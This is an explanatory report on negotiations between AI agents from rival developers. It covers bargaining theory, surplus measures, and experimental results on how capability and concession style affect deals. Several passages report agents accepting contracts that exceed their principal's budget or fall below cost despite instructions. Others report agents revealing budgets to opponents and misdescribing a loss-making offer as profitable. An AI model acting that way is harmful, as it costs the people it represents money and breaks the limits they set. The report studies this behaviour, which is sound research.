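# Bargaining between AI agents built by different developers

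## What do two bargaining agents divide, and how is the result measured?

An AI negotiating agent is a program that uses a large language model to make and accept offers on someone's behalf. Large companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents (MIT Sloan, 2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart's agents negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that an agent named FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. When both sides use agents, the two often run on models from rival developers.

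*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) simulated sales between a seller's agent running on OpenAI's o3 and a buyer's agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both 2025 models. The agents bargained over 400 listings from Craigslist and Amazon data. Each agent had a secret price limit, and for every item some price lay within both limits. When the two agreed, the buyer's agent secured on average 11.6% of the gain from the trade, and the seller's agent secured 88.4%.

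### One sale, worked through

An agent negotiates for a person or organisation, called its principal. Each principal has a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose the seller of a desk will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. The surplus, or total gain from a deal, is then $100 − $60 = $40, and the price determines how it is divided. At $80, each side gains $20, an equal split. At $90, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10.

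If the agents fail to agree, the owner keeps the desk, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal, which here is zero for both. At $105, the buyer would pay $5 more than the desk is worth to them. A deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal is a limit violation.

The surplus share is the fraction of the surplus that one side captures. At a price p, the seller's share is (p − 60)/40 and the buyer's is (100 − p)/40, so a $90 sale gives the seller 75% and the buyer 25%. For a buyer in this example, the Gemini agent's 11.6% would correspond to a price of about $95.36. Some experiments instead report the difference between the two sides' gains in money. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty between buying and selling agents, subtracts the buyer's gain from the seller's, which gives $20 for the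 $90 sale and zero for an equal split. Because this difference grows with the value of the goods, shares are more useful for comparing sales of differently priced goods, such as a desk and a car.

The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Imagine three selling agents that each try ten times to sell a desk like this one, always with the same two limits:

| Selling agent | Price when it sells | Seller's surplus share | Deal rate | Seller's average gain per attempt | Buyer's average gain per attempt |
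|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | $70 | 25% | 100% | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| Stubborn | $92 | 80% | 60% | $19.20 | $4.80 |
| Moderate | $84 | 60% | 90% | $21.60 | $14.40 |

The stubborn agent gets the largest share of the surplus in the deals it closes, and the yielding agent closes the most deals, but the moderate agent earns the most for its owner. Bergemann and colleagues multiply surplus share by deal rate, which gives 25% for the yielding agent, 48% for the stubborn one and 54% for the moderate one. The product is a fair summary of what a seller can expect, but it leaves out most of what buyers lose when sales fail. The stubborn agent fails to close four of ten sales, which destroys $160 of surplus in total.

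An agent can also have a high deal rate while making bad deals. If one of the yielding agent's ten sales had closed at $55, its deal rate would still be 100%, but its violation rate would be 10%. Liang and Xu found this pattern on a larger scale in negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest models in their sample (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) reached agreement 96.8% of the time, but in 19.2% of negotiations they accepted a contract that lost money for one party, even though they were instructed to reject such offers.

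Sometimes no deal is the right result. If the desk's buyer will pay only $50, every price violates the buyer's or the seller's limit, so the surplus share is undefined and the ideal deal rate is zero. An agent that always closes a deal would score very well on an ordinary deal-rate table but do harm in these cases. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for negotiating agents, therefore scores cases with no possible deal separately from cases where the limits overlap and from cases that test how an agent adapts to time pressure. Bergemann and colleagues also added 200 listings with no workable price to their 400 workable ones.

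To calculate any of these scores, the experimenter must know what the agents agreed, which is hard to determine when they negotiate in free text. A price in a chat message may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues made the agents submit offers and acceptances through separate commands, so that a program could read them directly. Liang and Xu used a language model to extract the final terms from the conversation, then checked 300 negotiations with another developer's model. The two models agreed every time on whether a deal existed, but a wider search found four contracts in which an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total payment.

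Two further measures describe how an agent arrives at its result. Anchoring means opening with an extreme offer that pulls the final price towards it. A simple measure of a seller's anchoring is the opening price divided by the reservation price, which is 2.0 if the desk's seller starts at $120. The concession rate is the share of its remaining margin that an agent gives up per round. A seller who drops from $120 to $96 in one round has conceded $24 of a $60 margin, or 40%.

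### Enlarging the surplus

Haggling over the desk's price only moves money from one side to the other, but settling a second issue as well can increase the total surplus. Suppose the seller owns a van and can deliver the desk at a cost of $5, while the buyer would otherwise pay $25 for transport. Including delivery raises the surplus from $40 to $60. At a price of $95, the seller gains $95 − $60 − $5 = $30, and the buyer, for whom the delivered desk is worth $125, also gains $30. If the agents had negotiated only the price and agreed on $80, each would have gained $20. Each agent's surplus share is 50% in both cases, so the share alone doesn't show that the price-only deal produces $20 less surplus.

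*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a simulated marketplace for negotiating agents, shows algebraically that when the two sides' gains are added together, the price cancels out but terms that the sides value differently do not. Negotiation researchers use the term log-rolling for trading concessions across issues. It need not involve money, as when a tenant accepts a longer lease in return for an earlier move-in date. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant can give way on this booking and receive a payment to spend on something its user wants more.

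In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) scored agents in a large competition between AI negotiators. They scored enlarging the surplus and claiming it separately, because an agent may be good at one and poor at the other. The scenarios included a chair sale, where only the price was open, and a tenancy and a job offer, each with several issues. They also counted the turns each negotiation took and scored the impression an agent left on its counterpart, which matters when the same parties will meet again.

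### What bargaining theory predicts

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from an opportunity to bargain. He set down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. If the two positions are interchangeable, both sides should gain equally. Striking out options that the two would not have chosen anyway should leave the result as it was. And since each person's satisfaction has no natural unit, the answer should not depend on the scale used to express it. A rule that picks one fair division from all the possible ones is a bargaining solution, and Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. (Rival solutions replace one of the conditions and can favour a different division.)

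For the desk, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p). It equals 300 at a price of $90 and reaches its maximum, 400, at $80. An equal split puts the price midway between the two limits, so changing either limit changes the predicted price. If a dealer offers the owner $70 for the desk, the owner has no reason to accept less from anyone else. The surplus then shrinks to $30, and the predicted price rises to $85.

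Equal gains are a special result for deals in which money can change hands. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife, which each of them values differently. Under the rule, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Jack receives a ball that Bill values more, because Bill has no other good way to compensate him. If the units were dollars and the two could use cash, they could choose the swap with the largest total gain and divide that gain evenly. Bill would keep the ball, the total would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

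The model also assumes that each bargainer knows the other's preferences and that both are equally skilled at bargaining. Experiments with AI agents drop both assumptions, usually on purpose, so they use the midpoint price more as a benchmark than as a prediction. *Used Car Salesbots?* uses it as a benchmark. When an agent does not know the other side's limit, the experiment substitutes the middle of the possible range for that limit.

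Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds the haggling itself. Two players take turns to propose a division, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal. A patience of 0.9 means that a dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents now. Let d1 be the patience of the player who proposes first and d2 that of the other. The responder will accept any offer at least as good as waiting one round and then proposing, so a shrewd proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest. If x is what player 1 keeps when proposing and y what player 2 keeps when proposing, then 1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

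x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

With d1 = d2 = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19 = 0.526 of the surplus, so a seller who makes the first offer for the desk would sell at about $81.05. If the buyer is less patient, with d2 = 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.2/0.28 = 0.714 and the price to about $88.57. If the seller is the less patient one (d1 = 0.8, d2 = 0.9), the seller's share falls to 0.357 and the price to about $74.29, so a modest difference in patience outweighs the advantage of moving first. As both players become very patient, the split approaches one half.

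In this model, rational players agree at once because both can work out where the haggling would lead, but AI agents do not. Liang and Xu told every agent both sides' patience values and compared the results with a related model in which the buyer also has private information about demand. That model predicted agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took 2.98. The agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting for delay but only 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% for the theoretical players. Patience still had a strong effect in the predicted direction, with the announced values accounting for 90% of the variation in surplus division that the experiment's main factors explained. However, an AI agent's patience is a number in a prompt, and an exchange of offers takes seconds, so a principal can instruct an agent to bargain as if delay mattered a lot or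 a little, regardless of how much it actually matters.

Secret reservation prices cause a further loss that skill cannot remove. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own valuation but only a range of possible values for the other's. They proved that if the two ranges overlap, no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, provided that both sides act in their own interest, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises the trade. This is because each side can gain by misstating its limit. A seller who pretends to have a higher floor gets a better price when the sale goes through, but the pretence sometimes prevents a sale that would have benefited both.

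Their worked example, in which each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, shows how large the loss can be. The best possible rules produce a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the bid is above the ask. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their valuation plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of theirs plus $8.33. For the desk, that means an ask of $65, a bid of $75 and a sale at $70. If the buyer had valued the desk at no more than $80, the bid would have been $61.67 and the sale would have failed, losing $20 of surplus. Over the whole range, seven in sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but these have the least to gain, so the loss is about 16% of the total surplus.

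The theorem assumes that valuations are spread continuously over a range. If the seller's valuation can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem still affects how a deal rate should be interpreted. When self-interested agents keep their limits secret, some negotiations fail because of that secrecy, and these failures are little evidence about the agents' competence. The theorem also assumes that the bargainers are willing to misstate their limits. Two agents that both disclosed their limits truthfully could close every worthwhile sale, but an honest agent facing a strategic one would give away most of its principal's surplus.

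### Why one agent does better than another

Agents from two developers can differ in capability, disposition, instructions and harness, and a final price does not show how much each contributed. Capability is how well a model can bargain, which includes holding to a limit over many rounds, calculating a profit and inferring the other side's position from its offers. Disposition is how the model tends to behave when it could just as well act differently. For example, it may tend to concede early, reveal its limit or look for an even split. Much of disposition comes from the model's value prior, the leanings about fairness, honesty and cooperation that it has from training, before any instructions. The instructions are the text in which a principal or a deploying company sets the goal, the limits and perhaps a strategy. The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, planning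 steps and tools.

An experiment can show what one of these contributes only if it holds the other three fixed. If a seller's agent has a stronger model, a better prompt and a tool for looking up past prices, a $90 sale could be due to any of them. Vaccaro and colleagues isolated the instructions by running every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The 253 participants in their competition, from more than 50 countries, each wrote a prompt, and the agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Differences between those agents therefore come from what people wrote. The harness can also change how an agent negotiates when the model stays the same. *From Chats to Markets* compares GPT-5.4 on its own with the same model inside the paper's agent software. On its own, the model answered a negotiation task with a short message and a single price. Inside the software, it described the situation,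 reasoned about the product image and proposed a contract covering several terms.

Capability and disposition are much harder to separate, because both are part of the model. Bergemann and colleagues gave o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same instruction template and the same tools, so neither the instructions nor the harness explains the 11.6%. The Gemini agent may have reasoned less well, or it may have had a stronger trained habit of accommodating the other side. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since either could make a buyer concede too soon.

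Liang and Xu come closer to separating capability from the effects of a developer's training. They use nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a common set of prompts. Comparing a company's stronger and weaker models mainly shows the effect of capability, and comparing the companies' best models mainly shows the effect of each developer's training. The separation is rough, because a company's weaker model may also be older and trained differently.

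Comparisons between models also need to account for the role each agent plays. Researchers use self-play, in which a model negotiates against a copy of itself, to measure how far a role favours one side, and cross-play, in which it negotiates against a different model, to compare the two models. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, where the seller always named the first price, DeepSeek-V3 took 51.5% of the surplus as seller in self-play, and o3 took 67.7%. The seller's advantage therefore depended partly on the model, so subtracting one standard allowance for it would misjudge both models.

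Even when all agents get the same prompt, the result applies only to that prompt. Liang and Xu found that the most profitable patience setting varied with the role and the model, so instructions that suit one developer's agent can handicap another's. They present their surplus shares as behaviour under one prompting regime and do not claim to have measured a fixed trait of each model.

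## Does the more capable model get the better deal?

The more capable model usually gets the better deal, at least against a much older model or a smaller one from the same developer. Two possible effects of capability are often treated as one. A more capable agent may enlarge the surplus by finding terms that suit both principals and by avoiding deals that fail or lose money, and it may also capture a larger share of it.

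### Haggling over retail prices

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises an experiment in which Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and their co-authors simulated retail sales. They took real products with their list prices and had a language model estimate each one's wholesale price. A Toyota Camry, for example, had a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. The buyer's agent received a budget and tried to pay as little as possible, while the seller's agent tried to charge as much as possible, with the wholesale price as its minimum. The two agents exchanged short messages, and another model judged whether the buyer had accepted.

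The experiment covered nine models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The main measure was the discount from the list price. To estimate the cost of a capability gap, the researchers started from sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and replaced one copy with a weaker model:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average payment |
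|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14% |

The 14% is a fall in what buyers paid, which is the seller's revenue, though Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. Profit falls by much more because the seller's costs stay the same. If the Camry sold at the average discount between two R1 agents, the seller's profit would be about $3,750. At the average discount GPT-3.5 conceded, it would be about $715, or 81% less.

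The 2% for buyers also looks small only because it is a percentage of the whole price. The Camry's list price is $5,399 above its cost. If the buyer would otherwise pay the list price, then at their average discounts an R1 buyer captures 31% of that difference and a GPT-3.5 buyer captures 15%.

The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Replacing the seller changed the average discount by 5 to 11 percentage points, and replacing the buyer changed it by 1 to 3. Part of this difference comes from the starting point. Two R1 agents settled 6% below the list price, so a weak buyer could lose only about 6 points of discount unless it paid more than the list price. A weak seller could usually lower the price by more than that before reaching its cost.

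Within the Qwen family, the model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got a better discount as a buyer than the 7-billion version and gave away less as a seller. Across all the models, however, parameter count was a fairly poor guide to bargaining results, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.93 for scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These correlations are rough, because each is based on at most nine models and one parameter count was estimated from outside sources, but they suggest that general ability matters more for bargaining than size does.

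### Broken budgets and other mistakes

Some agents lost money even without a skilled opponent. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone listed at about $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. As sellers, the same two models went below the wholesale price in 7.9% and 5.8% of negotiations.

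Better bargainers generally made fewer such mistakes, but there were exceptions. The more capable o3 broke the buyer's budget in 2.7% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. All the violations came from buyers whose budget was below the list price. The researchers had set some budgets below the seller's cost to see whether agents would walk away.

With generous budgets, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the list price, often after the seller's agent asked about the budget early in the conversation. The buyer's agent revealed it, the seller's agent raised its offer towards that number, and the buyer's agent accepted. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount was almost 9 points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. A user who tells an agent the full balance of a bank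 account may therefore pay more than one who sets a tight limit. Some agents, especially Qwen2.5-7B on a low budget, instead kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the negotiation ran out of rounds.

### Supply contracts and the size of the surplus

Liang and Xu studied supply contracts with two terms to negotiate, the quantity and the total payment. The seller made each unit for $30, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The buyer knew whether demand would be about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considered both equally likely.

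The quantity determines the total gain, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. When demand is high, a contract for 80 units produces an expected gain of about $2,161, compared with about $1,795 for 60 units, whatever the payment. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, a compromise that suits neither demand level.

In the main experiment, Liang and Xu crossed the two levels of demand with two choices of first proposer and four combinations of patience, giving 16 setups. Each of the nine models negotiated against itself 15 times in each setup, or 2,160 times in all. Further experiments with mixed pairs and altered prompts brought the total to 9,840 negotiations.

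The theoretical players in their comparison follow a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy and each updates its beliefs sensibly from the other's offers. If the buyer moves first, its offer reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer counters with an offer that the seller accepts in the second round.

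The three flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) always reached agreement and captured 98.9% of the possible surplus. The middle tier captured 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%. Stronger models also took longer, with the flagships needing 3.25 rounds and the weakest tier 2.75. After subtracting the delay costs written into the prompts, the flagships no longer had an advantage, keeping 65.3% of the possible surplus compared with 65.4% for the weakest models. The figures before delay costs are the relevant ones for a company that loses nothing by exchanging a few more messages.

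Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models create more value in a negotiation, while patience affects how that value is divided. Model tier accounted for 66% of the variation in efficiency that their main factors explained, but only 8% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. Together, those factors explained just 7% of all the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in division, so tier accounts for less than 5% of the variation in efficiency between individual negotiations.

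The 8% also comes from self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself. Self-play can show how capability affects the total, but if a stronger model is better at both buying and selling, the two copies' advantages cancel out, and the split may hardly change from tier to tier. Testing whether a stronger agent takes more from a weaker one requires cross-play.

The good and bad results can be divided by whether a model works through a problem in writing before answering, as well as by tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does, belongs to the weakest tier but captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, and only 2.9% of its contracts lost money for one side. The share of loss-making contracts was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the sample that do not reason this way. Many of their errors were in simple arithmetic. One buyer's agent offered $2,400 for goods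 with an expected revenue of about $2,161 and described the offer as leaving a small profit. Since the two are also among the oldest models in the sample, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Whichever is the cause, software that checks the profit before an agent signs would catch such errors.

### When does the weaker side still gain?

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini, in both roles. The average profits, before any cost of delay, make it possible to compare the two effects of capability in dollars:

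| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

Replacing the seller in a pair of GPT-5-mini agents with GPT-5.2 raised the total surplus by $61, but the GPT-5-mini buyer earned $93 less. Replacing the buyer instead raised the total by $72, but the GPT-5-mini seller earned $97 less. In both cases, the stronger agent took all of the added surplus and some of what the weaker agent would otherwise have earned.

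The weaker side gains from a stronger counterpart only if the total grows by a larger factor than the weaker side's share shrinks. Let T0 be the total against an equal opponent and s0 the weaker side's share of it, and let T1 and s1 be the same quantities against a stronger opponent. The weaker side gains if

s1 × T1 > s0 × T0

The GPT-5-mini buyer's share of total earnings fell from 45.8% to 37.6%, so the total would have had to grow by about 22% to make up for it. The total grew by 4%. Even perfect contracts would have raised the average total to only about $1,561, or 9% more than two GPT-5-mini agents achieved. At that total, the buyer would have needed a share of at least 42% to avoid earning less than before.

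Weak agents have more to gain from a strong counterpart when they would waste a lot of surplus bargaining with each other. Suppose two weak agents sell the desk from the earlier example for $80 without considering delivery in the seller's van, so that each side gains $20. A stronger seller's agent proposes delivery, which raises the surplus from $40 to $60. The buyer is better off with any share above one third, and a 40% share would be worth $24. Among the models Liang and Xu tested, GPT-4o-mini had the most room for this kind of improvement, since it captured only 84.6% of the possible surplus in self-play.

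How bad a deal is for the side with the weaker model also depends on the alternative. The GPT-5-mini buyer that earned $562 against GPT-5.2 did worse than against an equal but far better than with no deal. A small supplier whose contracts a large customer would never negotiate individually by hand might come out ahead even with a poor share of the new surplus, but a shopper who could have bought the same item from a human seller on better terms would be worse off.

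*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a possible remedy: giving agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. The profits in the table give a rough idea of the effect. In two negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, with each model selling once, the GPT-5-mini users make a combined $1,242 and the GPT-5.2 users make $1,755. If each agent were instead paired with the same model, the GPT-5-mini users would make $1,432, which is 15% more, and the GPT-5.2 users would make $1,534. Total profit would fall by about 1%. Sorting would protect the weaker side at little overall cost in this setting, but users of the stronger model would have no financial reason to take part.

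Capability was a less reliable guide to which model would get the better deal when the models came from different developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller of the three flagship models in cross-play, even though it captured almost all of the available surplus in self-play.

### More than thirty models in three games

Comparing two OpenAI models gives little evidence of how the effect changes over a wide range of capability. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. They used three types of game, in which agents divide a set of items, bargain over a treaty, or decide together which projects to fund (participatory budgeting). The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how far the agents' interests conflicted.

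The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated 100 points higher than another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. It reflects how much people like a model's answers, so it measures bargaining skill only indirectly. They also varied how much reasoning text a model could write before it replied.

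Judging whether a stronger agent took too much requires a standard of fairness. The Princeton thesis behind the paper, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for the items and the treaty. For the shared budget, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which people contribute in proportion to how much they value a project. If a $45 project is worth $60 to one participant and $30 to another, they pay $30 and $15. An exploitation index then compares the actual outcome with the fair one.

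Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models increased the joint gain and also took more from weaker opponents. This matches the dollar figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, but the study covered many more models and used different games. The shift from fair to exploitative play already appeared among the frontier models they tested. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

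The type of negotiation made a difference, though the evidence is less consistent. The paper reports that results were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic agreements, while groups sharing a scarce budget suffered more from poor coordination. Its preliminary games with more than two agents suggest that a capability advantage can persist in a group, and sometimes grow, as agents form coalitions. One version of the abstract for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* says that when interests conflicted strongly, results no longer rose steadily with capability.

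Extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results. When Liang and Xu varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2, more effort led to quicker agreements, which reduced the cost of delay, but it did not significantly change the total surplus before that cost or the buyer's share. Paying for more computation on the same model may therefore do less for a principal than switching to a better model.

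### Is the gap closing?

Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these experiments, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current agents. GPT-3.5, the weakest seller in the retail experiment, was already old in 2025, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer their developers' best models.

The gap in basic reliability has narrowed considerably. In Liang and Xu's self-play tests, none of the three flagships signed a loss-making contract, and neither did GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-32B signed one in 1.7% of its deals. A user who chooses a recent mid-priced model therefore avoids most of the errors that made GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B costly.

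*TERMS-Bench* tested 13 models and found that the leading ones close nearly every deal they should but still differ in how much surplus they extract. A Yale tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), also produced clear winners and losers. In Project Deal, where Anthropic's employees had Claude agents trade their belongings, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

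It is harder to say whether the gap in surplus share is widening, because these experiments use different goods, opponents and scores. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year, the share of the bargaining range that a single model kept typically varied by about 9 percentage points between types of supplier. A difference of a few points between two models in different experiments is therefore weak evidence of a trend. If the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found continues, the outcome will depend on how far the models that most people use fall behind the best ones. For example, a shopper with a small model on a phone could face a retailer with a much larger one in a data centre.

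A better harness, the software that guides a model through the negotiation, may help a weaker model catch up. *PieArena* (2026) compared the total surplus that models created in self-play with what pairs of people created in the same business negotiation. Without a harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did better than people, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, only matched people. With a harness, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash created significantly more surplus. Both sides in these tests used the same model, so the improvement was in the total surplus, and a weaker agent might still need different help to defend its share against a stronger one.

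## Are cooperative models exploited by tougher ones?

Two agents of similar capability can get different prices if one concedes sooner. In the experiments so far, agents that concede quickly tend to get worse deals, against mild opponents as well as tough ones. Friendly agents also earn less from each deal, but their friendliness helps them reach agreement and can raise their total earnings. People often call both kinds of agent cooperative, which makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is.

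### Five models in 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of tough and yielding models, a tournament at Yale between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. All five are 2025 models, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent today, but the results still show how different bargaining styles perform against each other.

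The seller posted a price, the buyer made a counteroffer, and the two alternated for up to ten rounds. Both agents could look up the item's past high and low prices, and either could walk away. The instructions advised every agent to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if the terms were bad, so an agent that conceded quickly was following its instructions poorly.

The table covers the 400 listings with a workable price and averages each model's results over all five opponents. It shows a seller's opening offer as a multiple of its reservation price, and a buyer's opening offer as a percentage below the seller's asking price.

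| Role and model | Surplus share | Deal rate | Opening offer | Concession rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 times | 55% | 6.9 |
| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 times | 43% | 7.1 |
| Seller: GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 times | 52% | 6.1 |
| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 times | 54% | 6.0 |
| Seller: DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 times | 50% | 6.0 |
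| Buyer: o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 39% cut | 47% | 6.5 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 40% cut | 51% | 7.1 |
| Buyer: DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 34% cut | 52% | 6.7 |
| Buyer: GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 36% cut | 53% | 6.1 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 37% cut | 67% | 5.7 |

o3 had the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate as both buyer and seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer, but it was an average seller.

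### Why the highest opening also closed the most deals

A seller who asks for three times its minimum might be expected to lose sales. To see why o3 did not, take the desk whose owner will accept no less than $60, and suppose that each seller's agent opens at its average multiple and then concedes at its average rate in every round:

| Seller | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Fourth offer |
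|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $182 | $115 | $85 | $71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $124 | $96 | $81 | $72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $118 | $89 | $75 | $67 |

By their third offers, o3 has cut its price by $98 and DeepSeek-V3 by $44, but o3 is still asking $10 more. A buyer with a limit of $100 can accept o3's price of $85. Because o3's cuts are so large, its price falls within the buyer's limit long before the ten rounds end.

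The same series of offers can also lead to a sale to a poorer buyer who will pay at most $75. This buyer has to refuse $85 but can accept the fourth offer of $71. The agent makes both sales and charges the first buyer about $14 more, whereas a seller who stopped at $85 would lose the second buyer. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to their willingness to pay. The high first offer may also work as an anchor.

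As a buyer, o3 did the opposite and conceded the least. If o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both opened at $60 for the desk and conceded at their average rates, o3 would next offer $79 and then $89, while Flash would offer $87 and then $96.

Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at an ordinary price as a seller and then conceded slowly. This earned it 72.6% of the surplus in the deals it closed, but it also had the lowest deal rate of any seller. Holding firm from a moderate opening seems to lose sales that o3 kept by opening high and then making large cuts. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the five models differ in much more than their opening offers and the tournament did not test the same model with different openings.

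### The buyer that conceded fastest

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bergemann and colleagues describe as a cautious buyer, made a first counteroffer 37% below the asking price, a slightly larger cut than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 made. But it then raised its bids much faster than any other buyer, which showed the seller how much it was prepared to pay. If a bid jumps from $60 to $87, the seller has no reason to settle for $80.

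A yielding buyer also closes fewer deals, and the reason is less obvious. Bergemann and colleagues connect the low deal rate with walking away early. A buyer that concedes quickly may leave early because it soon has nothing left to offer. Suppose the buyer's limit for the desk is $70. A Flash agent that opens at $42 would be bidding about $67 after two concessions, when a Gemini 2.5 Pro seller would still be asking $81. If the buyer then concludes that no deal is possible, it leaves two offers before the seller's price would have dropped to $67.

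The deal rates partly support this. The Flash buyer closed 91.5% of its negotiations with o3, the seller that cut its price fastest, and 83.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cut its price slowest. But it closed only 83.3% with DeepSeek-V3, which cut its price at a moderate rate. The published concession rates cover only completed deals, so they can't show how the buyer behaved in the negotiations that failed.

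The buyer's average share in each pairing shows how much depended on the opponent:

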